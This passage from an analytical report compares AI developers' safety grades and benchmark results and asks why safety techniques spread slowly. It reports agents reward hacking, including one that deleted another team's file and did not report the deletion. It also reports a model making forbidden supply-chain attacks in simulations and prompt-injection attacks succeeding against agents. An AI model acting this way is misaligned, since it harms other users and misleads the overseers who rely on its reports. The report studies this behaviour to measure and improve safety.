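| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three lowest-ranked companies failed overall. In the previous edition, the institute found a growing divide between the top three and the rest, partly because of "uneven adoption of robust evaluation practices" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta has improved its overall grade since then, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. If safety practices were steadily spreading from leaders to followers, more of the followers' grades should have risen.

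Z.ai and Alibaba came close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms but failed on risk assessment. This fits China's rules, which require filters and refusals but don't make companies publish tests for catastrophic risks.

The index is a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, and a company that tests its models in private gets little credit for it. Reviewers may also have become stricter as models became more capable, which would lower grades even if companies' safety practices had not changed.

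### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids the problem of disclosure by testing the models directly. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

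Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios with several runs of each. The published rate is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
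| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences between companies look large. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, which may mean they have a technique that hasn't reached Google DeepMind or xAI.

But Google DeepMind made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are 55 percentage points apart. Neon is only about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If one Google team was already using a method, secrecy between companies can't have kept it from another Google team.

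Google released Flash on 2 September and Neon eleven weeks later, so it might have developed or copied a better method in between. If so, the technique spread quickly. Google may also have put less work into preventing cheating in Flash, which was a cheaper model and its third Flash release in six weeks. Or the same training may have worked better on one model than the other.

Timing can't easily explain the gap in cheating rates within the Gemini 4 family. Google released Hydrogen only six days before Neon, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. The margins of error are wide, though. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent, for example, has a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

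Behaviour has also varied between OpenAI's models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. OpenAI still had whatever know-how it used on the earlier models, but that didn't guarantee that a new model would behave the same way.

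Companies can also lead on one safety problem and trail on another. In prompt injection, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Gemini 4 Argon did best on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time, and Claude models were close behind, according to IT之家. Attackers succeeded 64.7 percent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model had reached Claude Fable 5.1's score on a general capability index after 64 days, so Moonshot was much further behind on this safety problem than on capability.

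Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers. Its results cover only one point in time, so they can't show how long any technique took to spread.

### Why might safety techniques lag?

The adoption dates best fit the explanation that safety techniques spread slowly when companies have little incentive to adopt them. Public rules for model behaviour are easy to copy, but they expose a company to criticism and have spread slowly. Safeguards against biological misuse, which help a company justify releasing a model, have spread quickly even though they use computing power. The timing of safety policies also fits this explanation, since most appeared around a public deadline.

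Public rankings strengthen the incentive to improve capability. Stanford HAI points out that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly compare models on skills such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. A developer therefore gets less publicity for doing well on a safety test than for doing well on a capability test.

But incentives don't explain everything. Customers have good reason to object to an agent that deletes other people's files, yet Google still released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google may not have known how often the model cheated, or may have lacked a reliable way to stop it.

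Tacit knowledge explains much less of the difference. Training models to reason spread quickly even though it requires a lot of tacit knowledge, and publishing rules spread slowly despite requiring little. Tacit knowledge may matter more for how deeply developers adopt a technique, since interpretability tools took about two years to move from research teams into release assessments and products.

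Some safety techniques also spread slowly because they are immature. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after tests led it to doubt their usefulness. Training that improves one aspect of responsible AI has often made another worse. Some safety tests are also hard to standardise. Stanford HAI notes that a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. But developers report even jailbreak tests inconsistently, although these apply to most models.

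Some safety lags probably look longer than they are, because companies adopt techniques without disclosing it. Companies run many tests that they don't publish, and they have become more secretive since 2024. Their average score on a transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Secrecy can also hide early work on capability, as it did with OpenAI's reasoning models.

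Hidden adoption can't explain the slow spread of safety policies or public rules, because a company has to publish those to count as an adopter. Outside tests can also reveal some of what companies don't disclose. If DeepSeek had secretly added strong protection against jailbreaks to R1-0528, the model probably wouldn't have done so badly in CAISI's test.

Finally, developers may lack a safety technique because nobody has invented it yet. This can leave models unprotected even if rivals copy safety and capability techniques equally fast, because the adoption lag is measured from a technique's first use. Suppose one developer introduces a dangerous capability in January and a safeguard against it the following January. If a rival copies each after six months, both developers spend a year with the capability and no safeguard.

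### How the six predictions did

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Cheap, self-contained techniques spread first | Partly supported |
| 2. Techniques that need reorganisation spread late, or only on paper | Supported for written policies, otherwise untested |
| 3. Recipes full of tacit knowledge move with people | Untested |
| 4. Techniques that also improve the product spread like capability techniques | Supported by one case |
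| 5. Younger organisations adopt sooner | Contradicted, on weak evidence |
| 6. Developers that do their own safety research copy complex techniques sooner | Supported, but motive could also explain it |

Biological safeguards reached rivals' products faster than interpretability tools did, as predicted. But published safety tests didn't become routine at most developers, and public rules spread even more slowly. A technique that is self-contained and needs few resources can still spread slowly if developers have little reason to want it.

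*Reorganisation.* In their safety policies, companies copied decision procedures more than roles for people who could challenge a decision. The other half of the prediction, about safety teams that can stop a release, can't be tested because there are no dated cases.

Several people who had worked on human feedback moved between companies before their new employers used it, which fits the prediction that techniques relying on tacit knowledge spread when experienced staff change jobs. But Reflection AI used a paper to adapt a rival's method for training probes. A proper test would compare developers that hired experienced staff with those that didn't, and nobody has published one for these techniques.

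Human feedback spread to Anthropic, Google and Meta about as fast as reasoning did. It is the only technique in the table that clearly served both safety and product quality, so this result may not apply to other techniques.

The three youngest developers in the table, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, all received an F for governance from the Future of Life Institute, while two older ones, Google DeepMind and Meta, received a C− and a D+. These grades cover more than safety teams and don't show who acted first, but they suggest the opposite of the prediction about age.

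The three developers with the most safety papers were the first of the seven to work on sparse autoencoders. There is no dated record of interpretability tools being used by the developers with no papers on the institute's list. A stronger interest in safety could explain both the publishing and the earlier adoption.
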